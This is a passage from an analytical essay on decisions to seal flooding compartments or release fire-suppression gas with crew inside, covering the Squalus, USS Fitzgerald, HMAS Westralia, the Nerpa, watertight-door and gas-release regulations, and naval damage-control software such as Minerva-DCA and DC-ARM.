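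An interlock like this would never have to choose between people. It is also much easier to justify than an automatic door, at least in peacetime, because wrongly stopping a practice dive would lose the crew a morning, whereas a door that closed wrongly could kill somebody. In war, a submarine that could not dive while an aircraft was approaching could lose everyone aboard, so its captain would probably want a way to override the interlock.

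The interlock would also have needed an accurate reading of the valve's position. The indicator light showed the valve shut, so a device wired to the same signal would have let the dive go ahead. A mechanical link to the valve itself might have worked better. A machine programmed to close the door whenever the board showed an opening in the hull would have done nothing on the Squalus, because the board stayed green. A float switch in the after battery room would have detected the water but not the five men.

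### The destroyers in 2017

The crew of the Fitzgerald had even less time than the crew of the Squalus. Berthing 2 filled in a minute or less, but 28 of the 35 people in it escaped. The hatch closed only after the compartment was full.

Two months later, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. According to the Navy's report, a compartment called Berthing 5 flooded in about a minute. Two sailors got out and ten died. Probably nothing anyone did at an exit could have saved many more of them in that time.

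The three cases differ in what closing the exit could still change. Maness closed his door while people might have been alive and moving a few metres away. On the Fitzgerald, the sailors at the ladder kept the exit open until they had strong reason to think nobody could use it. On the McCain, flooding probably determined the outcome before anyone had much of a decision to make. A rule requiring a machine to close the exit as soon as a compartment flooded would treat all three cases alike, but it would have done by far the most harm on the Fitzgerald, where most of the people in the compartment were still climbing out.

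### How a powered door works

SOLAS regulation II-1/13 covers powered watertight doors on passenger ships. It is the most developed set of rules for a machine that closes a door on people the officer giving the order cannot see, though it does not apply to submarines or destroyers. An inspection checklist on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website, goes through the regulation point by point.

An officer at the bridge console can close all the doors together. A panel shows a red light for a door that is fully open and a green one for a door that is fully closed, and the light flashes red while a door is closing. The system for these lights must be separate from the one that moves the doors, so that a fault in the controls does not also produce a false reading. (A sensor that is itself wrong could still mislead the bridge, as on the Squalus.)

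| Step | Time under the rules |
|---|---|
| Alarm sounds before the door starts to move | 5 to 10 seconds |
| Door closes under power with the ship upright | 20 to 40 seconds |
| All doors close on an order from the bridge | No more than 60 seconds |
| Crew open or close one door by hand | No more than 90 seconds |

Together, the first two rows mean that a door should be shut between 25 and 50 seconds after the order. The delay gives people time to get through and makes the door less likely to catch somebody. But Berthing 2 filled in about 50 seconds. If the order came only after the crew had noticed the flooding, the next compartment could already be taking on a lot of water when the door closed.

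The International Maritime Organization therefore relies mainly on having the doors shut before an emergency. Its rules used to let national authorities permit certain doors to stay open at sea, but it removed that permission for ships built from 2020, as its *Revised Guidance for Watertight Doors on Passenger Ships Which May Be Opened* (2017) explains. Crew may still open a door to pass through, or while work nearby requires it, and must close it immediately afterwards. In fog, heavy weather, ice or busy waters, the guidance recommends opening doors only to let someone through. Like Modified ZEBRA on the Fitzgerald, this rule is set in advance and leaves fewer doors to close in an emergency.

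Under the same guidance, before crews may leave a door open for work, the ship's designers should check whether the ship would still float if a collision flooded the compartments on both sides of the door. The ship should settle at a lean of no more than 15 degrees and keep some ability to right itself. If it passes, holding that door open for one person should not sink the ship, provided the damage is no worse than the designers assumed. An officer or a machine with that result would have a good reason to wait. But each calculation assumes that only one door is open, so it would not justify holding two open.

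### Letting the person at the door open it

The console has two settings. In "local control", people open and close each door at the door itself, and it stays where they leave it. In "doors closed", every open door shuts. Anyone at a door can still open it by holding a handle, and the door closes again when they let go. Each side of the door has a handle, so both the person inside and a rescuer outside can open it.

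The bridge cannot open a door remotely. An officer who learns that somebody is behind a closed door can switch back to local control or send help, but someone at the door has to open it. This prevents a mistaken command from opening several doors at once, and it means that whoever reopens a door can see what is happening there.

This is an unusual form of supervised automation, because the person who can reverse the closure may be a junior sailor or someone the closed door would trap, rather than the officer who ordered it shut. Maness had to consider both the boat, which needed the door shut, and the five people who needed it open. With a powered door, the officer can attend to the ship while the people below deal with their own escape.

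This means that the officer's order only delays the people behind the door by some seconds, rather than condemning them, if they can reach the handle and use it. The officer doesn't need to know whether anybody is there. The crew on the bridge may even learn from the panel that someone behind the door is alive, which nobody on the Squalus could find out. If a closed door suddenly stops showing green, someone has most likely opened it.

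The added danger to everyone else is usually small. Suppose the water is one metre deep on one side of a door 1.2 metres wide, the widest that the rules normally allow, and the other side is dry. A little over two tonnes a second would pour through the open door, by a standard formula for water flowing over a weir. If the person let go with the door fully open, another 20 to 45 tonnes would pass before it shut. A large ferry weighing thousands of tonnes could probably survive taking that in once, but it might not if many people opened the door one after another or if wreckage jammed it open.

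On a submarine, opening a door with the same handle could kill everybody. At 240 feet, the water pressure on the hull is about seven atmospheres higher than the air pressure at the surface. If one of the 26 men had been alive and had opened the door after the Squalus reached the bottom, he would have let that water in on the other 33. The local override is a good answer only where the ship can survive a door being opened again, so a programmer could not copy it from a ferry to every vessel.

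### Crushing, water pressure and injury

Under the International Maritime Organization's guidance, a watertight door must close with enough force to overcome its own weight and the water flowing through the opening, even with the ship leaning 15 degrees. Anybody caught in the way is likely to be injured or killed. The protection on the Dutch checklist is an alarm, not a sensor that stops the door when it touches someone, as a lift door has. Such a sensor would save people on ordinary days, but in a flood, floating debris could set it off and keep the door open.

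*Local use of Watertight Doors* (2006), published by the ship insurer UK P&I Club, describes one such death. A crew member on a passenger ship was found crushed in a watertight door. Nobody saw it happen, but the crew member had either opened the door or tried to follow somebody else through as it closed. The doors were meant to be shut because the ship was at sea, and the bridge had kept them shut by leaving the console in the "doors closed" setting. The rules reserve that setting for emergencies and tests. The crew should have closed each door by hand while the bridge watched the lights.

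This death shows how the override can become dangerous, although one case doesn't show how often this happens. Using the emergency setting was an easy way to obey the rule about closed doors, but it meant that even on an uneventful day, anyone walking through the ship met doors that would start closing the moment they let go. Any programmed system that closes doors would need to account for this, because it could kill people when the ship was in no danger if it reacted to false alarms or if crews left it on for convenience.

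Getting through safely takes both hands. The handles are placed so that a person can hold the first one, reach through for the second, and keep the door open until they are clear. The insurer therefore warned that nobody should carry a load through a door without help. That presumably applies to a sailor carrying an unconscious shipmate. Two rescuers can manage if one holds the door while the other drags the casualty through, but a lone rescuer might have to choose between holding the handle and the casualty.

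Some people could not use the handle at all. The rules put it at least 1.6 metres above the floor, out of reach of someone lying injured beneath it. A person pinned under a locker could not get to it, and carbon dioxide from a firefighting system could make someone collapse before reaching it. The International Maritime Organization also recommends that only qualified people operate the doors. That is sensible on an ordinary day, but a passenger who had wandered below deck before a flood would not have been taught how to use the handle to escape.

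Deep water also makes the door harder to move with the handle. The force on a door rises with the square of the water's depth. On a door 1.2 metres wide, water one metre deep on one side presses about as hard as a weight of 600 kilograms. At two metres, it presses as hard as nearly 2.5 tonnes. The door slides, so the person does not have to push directly against that load, but the load resists the movement by pressing the door into its frame. The checklist requires the door to close with water one metre above the sill but sets no depth at which it must still open.

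The rules guard against a power failure. The doors must have an emergency electricity supply, and stored hydraulic pressure or a similar reserve must be enough to close them, open them and close them again. If that fails too, the crew can work a door by hand from either side, or from above the deck where the watertight walls end. But opening a door by hand may take up to 90 seconds, longer than the compartments on the two destroyers took to fill. A collision can also bend the wall around a door so that the door no longer moves.

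An officer therefore cannot treat the override as proof that closing the doors will trap nobody. If a door stays closed, the compartment may be empty or may hold someone who cannot reach the handle, and the panel shows the same green light in both cases. A flooding sensor that closed the doors without an officer could not distinguish the two cases either. Officers on the bridge do not have to decide about people who can use the local handle, but somebody still has to decide whether the ship can safely wait while a rescuer goes to the door for those who cannot.

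## Releasing gas with people missing: HMAS Westralia and the limits on automatic release

A person trapped behind a powered watertight door can usually open it again, but no one can reverse a gas drench, which fills a closed space with carbon dioxide or another gas to put out a fire. The gas can kill anyone inside. On 5 May 1998 the captain of HMAS Westralia, an Australian navy tanker, ordered a gas drench with sailors missing in the engine room. Four people died. Later findings put the deaths within five minutes of the fire starting, some 20 minutes before the gas was released, although a newspaper headline the day after the fire said it had forced the captain to sacrifice crew.

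### How the gas works

Carbon dioxide puts out a fire by diluting the air until there is too little oxygen for flames to burn. It does not cool the space much, so steel next to a burning engine can stay hot enough to light fuel again after the flames go out. The crew have to keep the room shut for some time, because opening it early lets air back in and the fire can restart.

International rules require a volume of carbon dioxide equal to at least 35 or 40 per cent of the engine room's volume, depending on how much of the shaft above it the designers count. At that concentration, the gas is poisonous in addition to reducing the oxygen in the air. Above roughly 17 per cent of the air, it can make someone unconscious within a minute. It also makes people breathe faster, so in a smoky room they take in more of the carbon monoxide that fires produce. Kennett, Gamble and Li (1998), in *Modelling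 of the HMAS Westralia Fire*, a study for the Australian defence department, cited research in which air with 5 per cent carbon dioxide halved the time that carbon monoxide took to incapacitate people.

The drench works best when the gas arrives quickly in a sealed room. The UK government's *Fixed Fire Extinguishing Installations*, a set of instructions for ship surveyors, requires a system to reach 85 per cent of the intended concentration in an engine room within two minutes. At least half the gas should come out in the first minute. Crew should be able to close from outside every opening that could let air in or gas out. An open hatch weakens the drench. Carbon dioxide is heavier than air and drains through low openings, and hot smoke leaving through high ones draws in fresh air.

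Rescuers, however, need an open door to get in. While a hose team is in the room, the captain cannot release the gas without endangering them too, and the fire keeps heating the neighbouring compartments. The captain therefore has to decide when to end the search.

### Twenty-six minutes on the Westralia

The main investigation produced the Royal Australian Navy's *Report of the Board of Inquiry into the fire in HMAS WESTRALIA* (1998). The Board's five members included a civilian inspector of marine accidents and a senior officer of the Western Australian fire service. The Defence Honours and Awards Appeals Tribunal's *Shingles and Manders and the Department of Defence* (2022), a decision about medals for two of the crew, also gives the Board's chronology.

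The ship left port at 9:00, after about six weeks of maintenance that included fitting new flexible fuel hoses to its main engines. At about 10:30 the crew noticed fuel coming from the port engine like water from a garden hose. They shut that engine down and set out firefighting equipment. Five minutes later the other engine caught fire. One of its fuel lines had burst and sprayed diesel onto a hot fitting.

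The Westralia's machinery was in one open space with ladders and partial decks, nearly 35 metres from the bottom plates to the top of the funnel, whereas most warships have several smaller machinery compartments. Thick smoke filled the space almost at once. Four people escaped into the machinery control room, which the crew abandoned at 10:38. A minute later, the engineering officer recommended flooding the engine room with carbon dioxide. The captain, Commander Stuart Dietrich, did not accept the recommendation, because the crew thought one person was still inside.

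At 10:50 the first hose team entered through intense heat from a platform high in the engine room. Officers then pulled the team out so that they could release the gas, which they did at 11:01, 26 minutes after the fire started. The tribunal describes the team's task as fighting the fire. A naval base commander told reporters at the time that search parties had gone in and the fire had forced them back. The same people were probably both fighting the fire and searching.

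Other accounts put the decision earlier. The Herald's *Navy ship blaze kills four* reported that Dietrich abandoned the rescue and sealed the room after ten minutes, and Kennett and colleagues also put the gas release ten minutes into the fire. The Board's time is more credible because it fits a sequence of other recorded events, including the hose team's entry at 10:50, although the Board noted that witnesses often disagreed about times. The crew may have closed the room early and released the gas later.

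It is also unclear whether Dietrich believed his order endangered one person or four. At 10:39 the crew thought one person was missing. According to the Defence Honours and Awards Appeals Tribunal's *Cain and the Department of Defence* (2017), James Cain, who led the third hose team, was told before he went in at 11:51 that four were unaccounted for. The count rose at some point between those times. An automatic system that relied on the crew's first count would have undercounted the missing by three.

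The crew had also not rehearsed this part of the emergency when they practised for an engine-room fire five days earlier. The Board found that the planned exercise had not covered handling casualties or operating the gas drench, both of which Dietrich had to consider when deciding whether to release the gas.

### What the gas did to the fire

Some of the gas bottles failed to open when the crew triggered the drench by remote control, and someone had to open them by hand seven minutes later. The crew then checked the engine room's outer walls for hot spots and concluded that the fire was still burning. A second hose team went in at 11:26.

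Cain's team took over at 11:51. He later said the room was like an oven. Only he had a thermal camera, and its screen went white. The team found a man, and the deck plates buckled under them as they tried to move him. When they put down their hoses, they felt the heat build again behind them. Other crew members pumped foam in through the funnel. The first team went in a second time, found the other three bodies, and reported at 12:32 that the fire was out.

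The modelling results were rather different. Kennett and colleagues concluded from melted light fittings and blistered paint that the main fire had burned about 30 litres of diesel in roughly a minute. Smaller fires may have continued for a long time, but at less than a tenth of the heat. They also found evidence that the gas had worked. A diesel generator kept running in the engine room throughout, and a television helicopter filmed it puffing smoke rings, a sign that it was short of oxygen. They estimated that oxygen in the air had fallen to about 8 per cent, too low for normal burning.

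These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The crew had not used the exhaust fans, so the room stayed hot long after the main fire, and hot metal as well as flames can turn a thermal camera's screen white. Some air may also have come back in when the second team opened the door. But Cain reported that the heat grew once his team stopped spraying, which is hard to explain unless something was still burning. The 8 per cent figure is also based on how one engine behaved in one part of a very large room.

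It is therefore hard to say whether the gas saved the ship. A Navy spokesman told reporters that 20,000 tons of fuel could have ignited and killed everyone aboard. Only a pump room separated the engine room from the fuel tanks, and the crew reported paint blistering there at 11:17, after the gas release. Sailors were already cooling the wall there with hand-held extinguishers, and the Board credited cooling of this kind with helping to contain the fire. The gas may have stopped a small fire from growing. At 11:01, Dietrich could not have known that the worst of the burning had probably ended before he received the first recommendation to use the gas.

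It is also unclear how well the system suited the ship. In *Fire at Sea*, Gilbert's review of Kathryn Spurling's book about the disaster, a former civilian naval engineer asks who replaced the ship's steam drench with carbon dioxide, and where the calculations are. He does not claim that the system was too small. But a captain about to use it with people inside would need to consider its chance of working nearly as much as the chance that they were alive.

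### Whether anyone was alive

The Independent's *Fire forces captain to sacrifice crew* said that four sailors died when their captain was forced to flood the engine room with carbon dioxide. The Irish Times' *Navy supports captain's action* described his order as "sealing the death of four young crew members". But the Independent also quoted the base commander, Allan Johnston, who believed that all four had died "in the initial flash", which would mean that the captain's order killed none of them.

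The four died of acute smoke inhalation within five minutes of the fire starting, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Industrial* entry on the fire, which lists the Board's report and the 2003 coroner's inquest among its sources. Both versions were therefore wrong, because the four did not die in a flash or from the gas.

The carbon monoxide estimates make this plausible. Kennett and colleagues used a rule of thumb that a dose is fatal when the concentration in parts per million, multiplied by the minutes of exposure, reaches about 35,000. They estimated an average of about 1,900 parts per million in the room, which would have given someone a fatal dose after about 18 minutes, at about 10:53. Smoke from a sooty flame can contain ten times as much, enough to kill in under two minutes. Death within five minutes would require an average of 7,000 parts per million,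 well below the level such smoke can reach. The rule is rough, especially at high concentrations, and leaves out heat and carbon dioxide.

By this calculation, a survivor at 11:01 was unlikely but possible. Someone could have found clearer air, perhaps where the model showed fresh air sinking from the funnel. Dietrich did not have the calculation, which the scientists made after inspecting the damage and testing pieces of the ship.

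| Time | What the crew had to go on | What later evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 10:36 | A fire one minute old, with people still getting out | Some or all of the four were alive |
| 10:39 | One person thought to be inside | Four were inside, and at least one may still have been alive |
| 10:50 | No word from the missing; a hose team able to enter | All four had been dead for about ten minutes |
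| 11:01 | A hose team back out; no survivor found | All four had been dead for about 20 minutes |

Given these times, the refusal at 10:39 looks better than press coverage of the final order would suggest. The fire was four minutes old. If the deaths took up to five minutes, gas released then could have reached someone who was still breathing. That person would very probably have died of the smoke anyway, but nobody on the bridge could have been sure of that. Waiting did expose about 90 other people, and the hose team that Dietrich sent in, to 22 more minutes of risk.

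The later finding does not by itself show that the order at 11:01 was right. If one sailor had been alive in a corner, Dietrich would have had the same information and presumably given the same order, and the headline would have been accurate. Commander Martin Campbell, another officer, told the Independent that Dietrich "would have weighed up the risk to any survivors". One would expect that of a captain, but it is a colleague's assumption and not Dietrich's own account. The order should be judged on whether Dietrich had looked for long enough, given the danger to the ship. He had held back the gas, sent a team into the room and got it out again. It is difficult to see what else he could have learned without risking more people.

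Carbon monoxide sensors at several heights could have supplied some of the missing information. A computer could have used their readings to estimate the total dose that someone inside had received and report it to the bridge, which would have helped the captain decide whether to give the order. But the fire quickly damaged the cables above it, cutting off some communications, and could have cut off the sensors too. A dose calculated for the room would also be a poor estimate for anyone who had reached a breathing set.

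Ordering the release of gas also differs morally from closing a hatch. Closing a hatch leaves the person inside with the water that was already there, while releasing carbon dioxide adds something lethal to the room. If a sailor had found a pocket of breathable air, the gas could have killed someone the fire had spared, which is harder to describe as letting die. The doctrine of double effect could still permit the order for the same reason it could permit closing a hatch. But an officer should want stronger evidence before releasing gas than before closing a hatch that somebody can reopen.

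As on the Squalus, different decisions earlier might have spared the captain this one. Coronial's *Inquest into the Deaths of Shaun Damian Smith, Phillip John Carroll*, an AI-generated summary that warns of possible errors, reports that the coroner blamed fuel hoses that were never designed for the pressure pulses in the engines. The Navy had reportedly bypassed the engineering review that should have come before such a change. If the summary is accurate, that review could have saved four people without anyone having to choose between lives.

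### The rule on automatic release

Under paragraph 2.1.3.4 of chapter 5 of IMO's *Fire Safety Systems Code*, the international rule is that automatic release of the extinguishing gas "shall not be permitted, except as permitted by the Administration", meaning the government whose flag the ship flies. The Code came into force in 2002, and the paragraph's present wording comes from IMO's *Resolution MSC.206(81)* (2006), in force since July 2010.

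This ban covers all fixed gas systems in the chapter, not only those that use carbon dioxide, but it has one broad exception. A government may allow automatic release, and the paragraph sets no test for when it may do so, such as how many people might be inside or how reliable the sensors are. A government could allow it for a locked cabinet that nobody can enter, or for a staffed engine room. The rule puts the burden on whoever wants automatic release, but it does not forbid it outright.

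A machine can still do the rest of the work. The British instructions accept systems in which releasing the gas also stops the fans and closes the fire dampers, provided that the crew can override them. A release can include a timed delay, preferably with a bypass. The warning alarm starts automatically, for example when somebody opens the control cabinet. *UI SC132*, an interpretation by IACS, the association of the private classification societies that inspect ships, requires the alarm to sound for as long as people need to get out, and for at least 20 seconds.

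How long people need to escape depends on the fire. On the Westralia, the escape ladders led up through the hottest gas. The modelling predicted that the temperature at the top of one ladder would reach 300 to 400 degrees Celsius after one minute, and that smoke would be down to head height at the bottom of the room after two. An evacuation time measured in a drill, with the lights on and clear air, would have been very little help in estimating how long escape would take in that fire.

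Suppose an automatic system on the ship had detected the fire within half a minute, sounded its alarm for 20 seconds and released the gas. The gas would have started to arrive before 10:36, when four people were escaping and the other four were probably still alive, so it could have killed up to eight people. If Kennett and colleagues are right about how long the spray fire lasted, it had nearly burned itself out by then, and the gas would have gained little. A longer fire could reverse this result, because early gas would then protect the ship much better. But a detector could not have distinguished a short fire from a long one in the first half minute.

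Buildings on land often use the opposite arrangement. The *Guidance Document on Fixed Gaseous Fire Extinguishing Systems* from the FIA, a British fire protection trade association, describes automatic systems designed to deal with a fire "without human intervention". Its preferred procedure is for everybody to leave at the first alarm, because people who go to investigate a fire put themselves at risk. That is a good argument for automation in a computer room with a door to the corridor. According to the guidance, the main reason for fire protection in such rooms is the cost of losing the equipment, not a serious danger to life.

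Automatic release has a larger benefit at sea than on land, because people outside the room may drown or burn if the fire spreads. It is also more dangerous, because engineers work in the protected space and may have to climb several ladders to get out. Once out, they can only go to another part of the same ship. According to the guidance, even on land some owners want a person to investigate before the gas is released.

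### When there is no fire: the Nerpa

On 8 November 2008, the Russian nuclear submarine Nerpa was on trials in the Sea of Japan when its firefighting system filled part of the boat with gas, although there was no fire. Twenty people died, 17 of them civilians. The boat was carrying 208 people, far more than its normal crew, because shipyard workers and specialists were aboard to test it.

The gas was a type of freon, not carbon dioxide. According to Russian press reports, it also contained tetrachloroethylene, a toxic solvent that should not have been there. If so, whoever supplied or accepted the gas caused part of the harm, regardless of how the release began.

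Investigators soon blamed a sailor, Dmitry Grobov, saying he had set off the system without permission. Prosecutors charged him and the captain, Dmitry Lavrentyev. The defence pointed to faults in the equipment. A jury acquitted both men in 2011, and after a higher court sent the case back, a second jury also acquitted them. The cause remains in dispute, because the acquittals do not establish that the electronics failed.

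Whether a sailor at a panel released the gas by mistake or a fault released it, the system required too little deliberate action, so both explanations point to much the same protection. The British instructions for merchant ships call for two separate controls, one to open the valve on the pipe into the room and another to let the gas out of its bottles. They also call for safeguards against accidental release and, as far as practicable, malicious use. With two controls, a careless person would have to make two mistakes to release the gas. The controls also protect against a faulty circuit, but only if the same circuit does not operate both.

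The Westralia's captain was deciding what to do about a fire that everyone could see, whereas an automatic system would be deciding every minute of every voyage, almost always when nothing was wrong. Let *g* be the number of real fires per ship each year in which automatic release would help, and *s* the number of lives it would save in each, after subtracting anyone the gas killed. Let *f* be the number of false releases per ship each year, and *m* the number of people each would kill. Automatic release saves lives overall only if *g* × *s* is greater than *f* × *m*.

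Suppose such a fire happens once in 500 ship-years and automatic release saves five people. The system then saves an average of one life per 100 ship-years. If a false release would kill two engineers, there must be fewer than one false release in 200 ship-years for the system to save more lives than it takes. These numbers are invented, but the Nerpa shows how wrong an estimate of *m* can be on a crowded boat. A government that wanted to use the exception in the code could at least require the owner to provide a value for *f*, measured on ships at sea, before allowing a system to release gas into a room where people work.

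## Automated damage control on warships

In the 1990s the US Navy began funding software that could direct damage control, partly because large crews are expensive. The early systems could work out which fire to fight first and which burst pipe to shut off. Their designers explained in detail how the software assessed the ship's condition, but gave it no obvious way to take account of a trapped sailor.

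### How Minerva chose an action

Minerva-DCA was an expert system, a program built from the knowledge of human specialists, that did the job of a ship's damage control assistant. *Automated Instructor Assistant for Ship Damage Control* (Bulitko and Wilkins, 1999) reports that the program saved 89 more ships than Navy officers did in about 500 simulated crises, an improvement of 76 per cent. *Using Petri Nets to Represent Context in Blackboard Scheduling* (Bulitko and Wilkins, 1999) explains how one version, Minerva-5, reasoned.

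The program repeated the same steps throughout an emergency. It listed possible actions, such as sending a team to investigate a room or fight a fire there. It predicted the state of the ship up to ten minutes ahead, with and without each action, and scored the predictions. It then ordered the action with the best score.

Minerva made its predictions with a Petri net, a diagram of conditions and the events they lead to. In a simplified example, if fire has engulfed a compartment and no team is fighting it, the net predicts that the fire will spread to the neighbouring compartments in five to seven minutes. The net represents uncertain times as ranges. If a generator room gets hot enough to ignite between 5:33 and 6:12 into the exercise, and ignition can take up to two minutes, the net puts the start of the fire between 5:33 and 8:12. Bulitko and Wilkins used rough rules like these because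 a full physical simulation ran about a thousand times too slowly.

The score depended on how long the ship had before a major disaster, such as an explosion in a missile compartment. An action earned points if it delayed the disaster or settled an important question. For example, investigating a possible fire does not help the ship directly, but it is worth doing because a real fire would matter so much.

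A search for a missing sailor could have earned points in the same way, but only if a missing sailor affected the score. The inputs that Bulitko and Wilkins name are the state of the compartments and of vital equipment. People appear in the published part of the net only as repair teams that are ready or busy. The two researchers list casualties among the problems that damage control has to deal with, but a trapped sailor seems to have had no value in the score.

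A system with such a score would close a compartment whenever that delayed the disaster, even by a few seconds and with half the crew inside. In the sum for the Fitzgerald, this amounts to setting *k*, the number of living people below, to zero, so that any added danger to the ship, however small, justifies closing the hatch. Minerva's list of actions seems to have included flooding a compartment on purpose, which crews do to stop ammunition from exploding, so leaving people out of the score could have mattered on a real ship.

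The figure of 89 ships comes from counting a ship as saved only if it had no active crisis after 25 minutes. The officers, Minerva-5 and an earlier version of it each handled 160 ships. By that measure, Minerva-5 saved 117 and the officers saved 28. (The 76 per cent appears to be the difference, 89, divided by 117.) But another 93 of the officers' ships had survived so far with fires or floods still going on, and the officers might have saved many of them given more time. Minerva-5 lost 21 ships and the officers lost 39, a difference of 18.

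None of the possible outcomes included crew deaths, so an exercise that ended with every fire out and twenty sailors dead would have counted as a ship saved.

The Navy used Minerva to teach students at its officer school in Newport, Rhode Island, where the system explained its own choices and criticised theirs. If it marked them by the same score, a student who delayed an order so that shipmates could escape got no credit for saving them. That would have poorly prepared an officer who, like Lloyd Maness on the Squalus, later had to act on training with no time to think.

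### A controller that could act or advise

The Navy's Damage Control – Automation for Reduced Manning (DC-ARM) programme set out to build software that could operate a ship's equipment. *Automation for Reduced Manning (DC-ARM) Intelligent Controller* (Stover, Barr and colleagues, 2000) describes an early version that managed a single compartment. The researchers tested it in a transparent model room to which they could add smoke, water and heat.

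The controller received three temperature readings, the rate at which each was changing, the density of the smoke, the water level and the concentration of hydrocarbon vapour. From these it calculated a confidence between 0 and 1 that there was a fire, a flood or some other danger. It also rated the severity of each danger from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that only immediate action could prevent catastrophic damage, and dealt with the most severe first.

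One of the controller's possible responses was to close the compartment, which in the model meant shutting a set of dampers. The controller rated how bad the fire or flood was but not the harm its own response might do, and none of its inputs could show whether anyone was in the compartment.

A supervisor could order "Automatic Response Off", after which the controller kept planning and reporting what it would have done but sent no commands to the equipment. This one setting determined whether the program provided decision support or supervised automation. A navy that bought such a system for its advice could later delegate decisions to it without writing new code. The navy might also do so without first checking whether the plans took account of people, a check that matters less while an officer reads each plan.

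### The 2001 trials

The programme aimed to cut the number of people a destroyer needs for damage control from 105 to 45. It ended with test fires aboard the former USS Shadwell, a Navy research ship in Mobile, Alabama. In the *DC-ARM Final Demonstration Report*, Williams, Farley and colleagues (2003) concluded that the reduction was possible with the right automation and procedures.

Automation accounted for only part of the reduction in team size. In trials in 1998, a reorganised team of 70 had already done as well as the usual 105, using equipment that new ships carried anyway. In 2001, only 24 people took part, about half of the planned team of 45. The reasoning seems to have been that if half the team could handle one major incident, the full team could handle two at once.

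In trials in 2000, the officer in charge ordered the main actions by voice and other people carried them out from a console. By 2001 the software did some of these actions by itself. The officer could override it, so this was supervised automation.

| Task | Who or what did it in 2001 |
|---|---|
| Spray water mist on a fire | The software, once it rated the fire as medium or larger |
| Cool the compartments around a fire | The software, where the mist system still worked |
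| Isolate a break in the fire main, the pipe that supplies the hoses | The software, by shutting valves |
| Set fire boundaries where the mist system was damaged or missing | The crew, on the officer's orders |
| Clear smoke from the passageways | The officer, with a switch |
| Send people to particular jobs | The officer, partly on the software's recommendations |
| Open and close doors | The crew; sensors showed the software each door's position |

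This division of work limited the software to actions that rarely do serious harm. Steam from the water mist can hurt people inside, and shutting a valve could leave a hose team without water, but an officer who noticed either mistake could reverse it quickly. Neither is much like closing a door on somebody, so the trials are good evidence for automating pumps and valves but provide little evidence about automating doors.

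The wartime tests showed how such a system might behave when its sensors fail. They simulated a hit by one missile with a medium-sized warhead. Williams and colleagues assumed that the blast had destroyed every sensor in the compartments it reached. In some neighbouring compartments, they distorted the readings by up to 50 per cent or multiplied them by a random number to imitate a loose connection. When the software lost its readings from a compartment, it got the mist ready in the compartments next to it and turned it on if they reached 60 degrees Celsius.

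That is a sensible precaution with water. If a designer applied the same rule to doors, the system would close off compartments it had lost contact with, and the people inside would be those most likely to need help. The plan for 45 people kept eight investigators, working in pairs, to inspect the damage. The smaller crew still relied on people to find out what the sensors could not report.

In the wartime tests, the crew and the software had to contain the fire, isolate broken pipes and keep conditions bearable around the blast area before they could attack the fire itself. Searching the blast area for survivors was not one of their goals, and the planners seem to have assumed that nobody there could be saved. This may be realistic for rooms that a warhead has torn open, but it meant that nobody in the trials had to choose between protecting the ship and waiting for someone to get out.

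The tests used 80 degrees Celsius as the limit of the heat that people could stand. Williams and colleagues chose this limit for response team members who wore breathing masks and had no bare skin. A sailor asleep in the next compartment when the missile hit would have had no mask and some exposed skin. If a programmer used the same limit to estimate whether a trapped person was still alive, the estimate would be too optimistic, and the system might keep a door open for someone who had already died.

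### Digital twins and newer decision aids

*Agent-Based Approach for Ship Damage Control* describes SINGRAR, a decision aid that the Portuguese Navy uses in battle to help commanders keep equipment and supporting systems running. It is a fuzzy expert system, which means its rules can apply partially. Like Minerva, it deals mainly with the condition of the ship, but a person decides what to do with its advice.

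Engineers have since made much faster predictions possible. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular ship, continually updated with sensor data. Researchers at China's Naval University of Engineering and Coast Guard Academy set out a plan for one in *Digital Twin Framework for Predictive Simulation and Decision Support* (2025). Their system would use simplified models, trained on detailed simulations, to forecast flooding, fire and smoke within seconds. The plan consists largely of targets, so it does not show that the system would work in an emergency at sea.

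The framework has four levels. At the first level, the twin is a fixed model of the ship. At the second, it simulates the emergency as it develops. At the third, it offers the officer two or three ranked plans within five seconds, and the officer approves one. At the fourth, it sends commands to pumps, valves, ventilation and the equipment that closes off compartments. Only safety-critical commands need a person's confirmation, but a person can override any command.

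Five seconds would be quick enough even for the sleeping compartment on the Fitzgerald, but an officer may not be able to check the plan and confirm it in the time left. Closing a door on someone ought to count as safety-critical, but the sensors in the plan measure pressure, temperature, smoke and the ship's movements, so they could not reliably show whether anyone was there. A designer could require confirmation for every door, but this would sacrifice much of the speed that automation was meant to provide.

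The framework also has a target of 90 per cent for "decision accuracy", which compares a decision's result with a preset goal. If the goal is to halve the rate of flooding, a decision that cuts it by 45 to 55 per cent counts as accurate, even if it does so by trapping two sailors. Like Minerva's score, this measures only whether the machine controlled the water, although the designers could add a measure of harm to the crew.

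Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory focused more on the people using the software. In *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, Cooke and Tate (2023) described exercises in which military advisers played the captain, the marine engineering officer and other roles in a simulated naval mission. About ten programs helped them navigate, assess threats and manage the ship's power. One, IBIS, dealt with how the ship could withstand and recover from damage. The advisers had little training with the programs, so the exercises were more useful for finding problems than for measuring how well an experienced crew would do.

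Tate and Cooke reviewed the whole project in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (command and control) and suggested choosing how much to automate according to the time available, the risk and the complexity of each decision. These considerations conflict in the case of the hatch, because a shortage of time favours letting the machine decide and the risk of killing somebody favours leaving the decision to a person. They also found that programs sometimes recommend incompatible actions, and tested another program to resolve such conflicts. A damage control program could conflict in the same way with one that looked after the crew, and the rule for resolving the conflict would then contain the moral choice.

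Yu, Rowan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Decision-Support Tools on Novice Workload in VR*, also tested whether advice helps people in a fire, by having 33 participants lead firefighting teams in virtual reality. Spoken instructions raised their scores by about 10 per cent on average, more than text on a display did. The instructions did not measurably reduce participants' mental effort, and participants seemed largely unaware of how much harder the job was without the instructions.

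This is fairly good evidence that decision support helps beginners follow a procedure. Participants had to identify the type of fire, cut off the electricity, watch their team's air supply and report injured people. These tasks all have an accepted right answer, which the decision to seal a compartment with someone inside may not. Beginners who cannot tell how well they are coping may also find it hard to judge when the machine's advice is wrong, and they would probably hear "close the hatch" in the same confident voice as the rest of its advice.

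### Calculating expected deaths

A programmer could make any of these systems account for the crew's lives by having it compare expected deaths, the average number of people who would die if the same situation happened many times. For example, a ship might have 90 people aboard, four of them trapped in a flooding compartment. If the crew seal it at once, those four die and everyone else lives. If they wait one minute, two of the four escape before the crew seal it, and the other two die. But waiting adds a probability *p* that the ship sinks and all 90 die.

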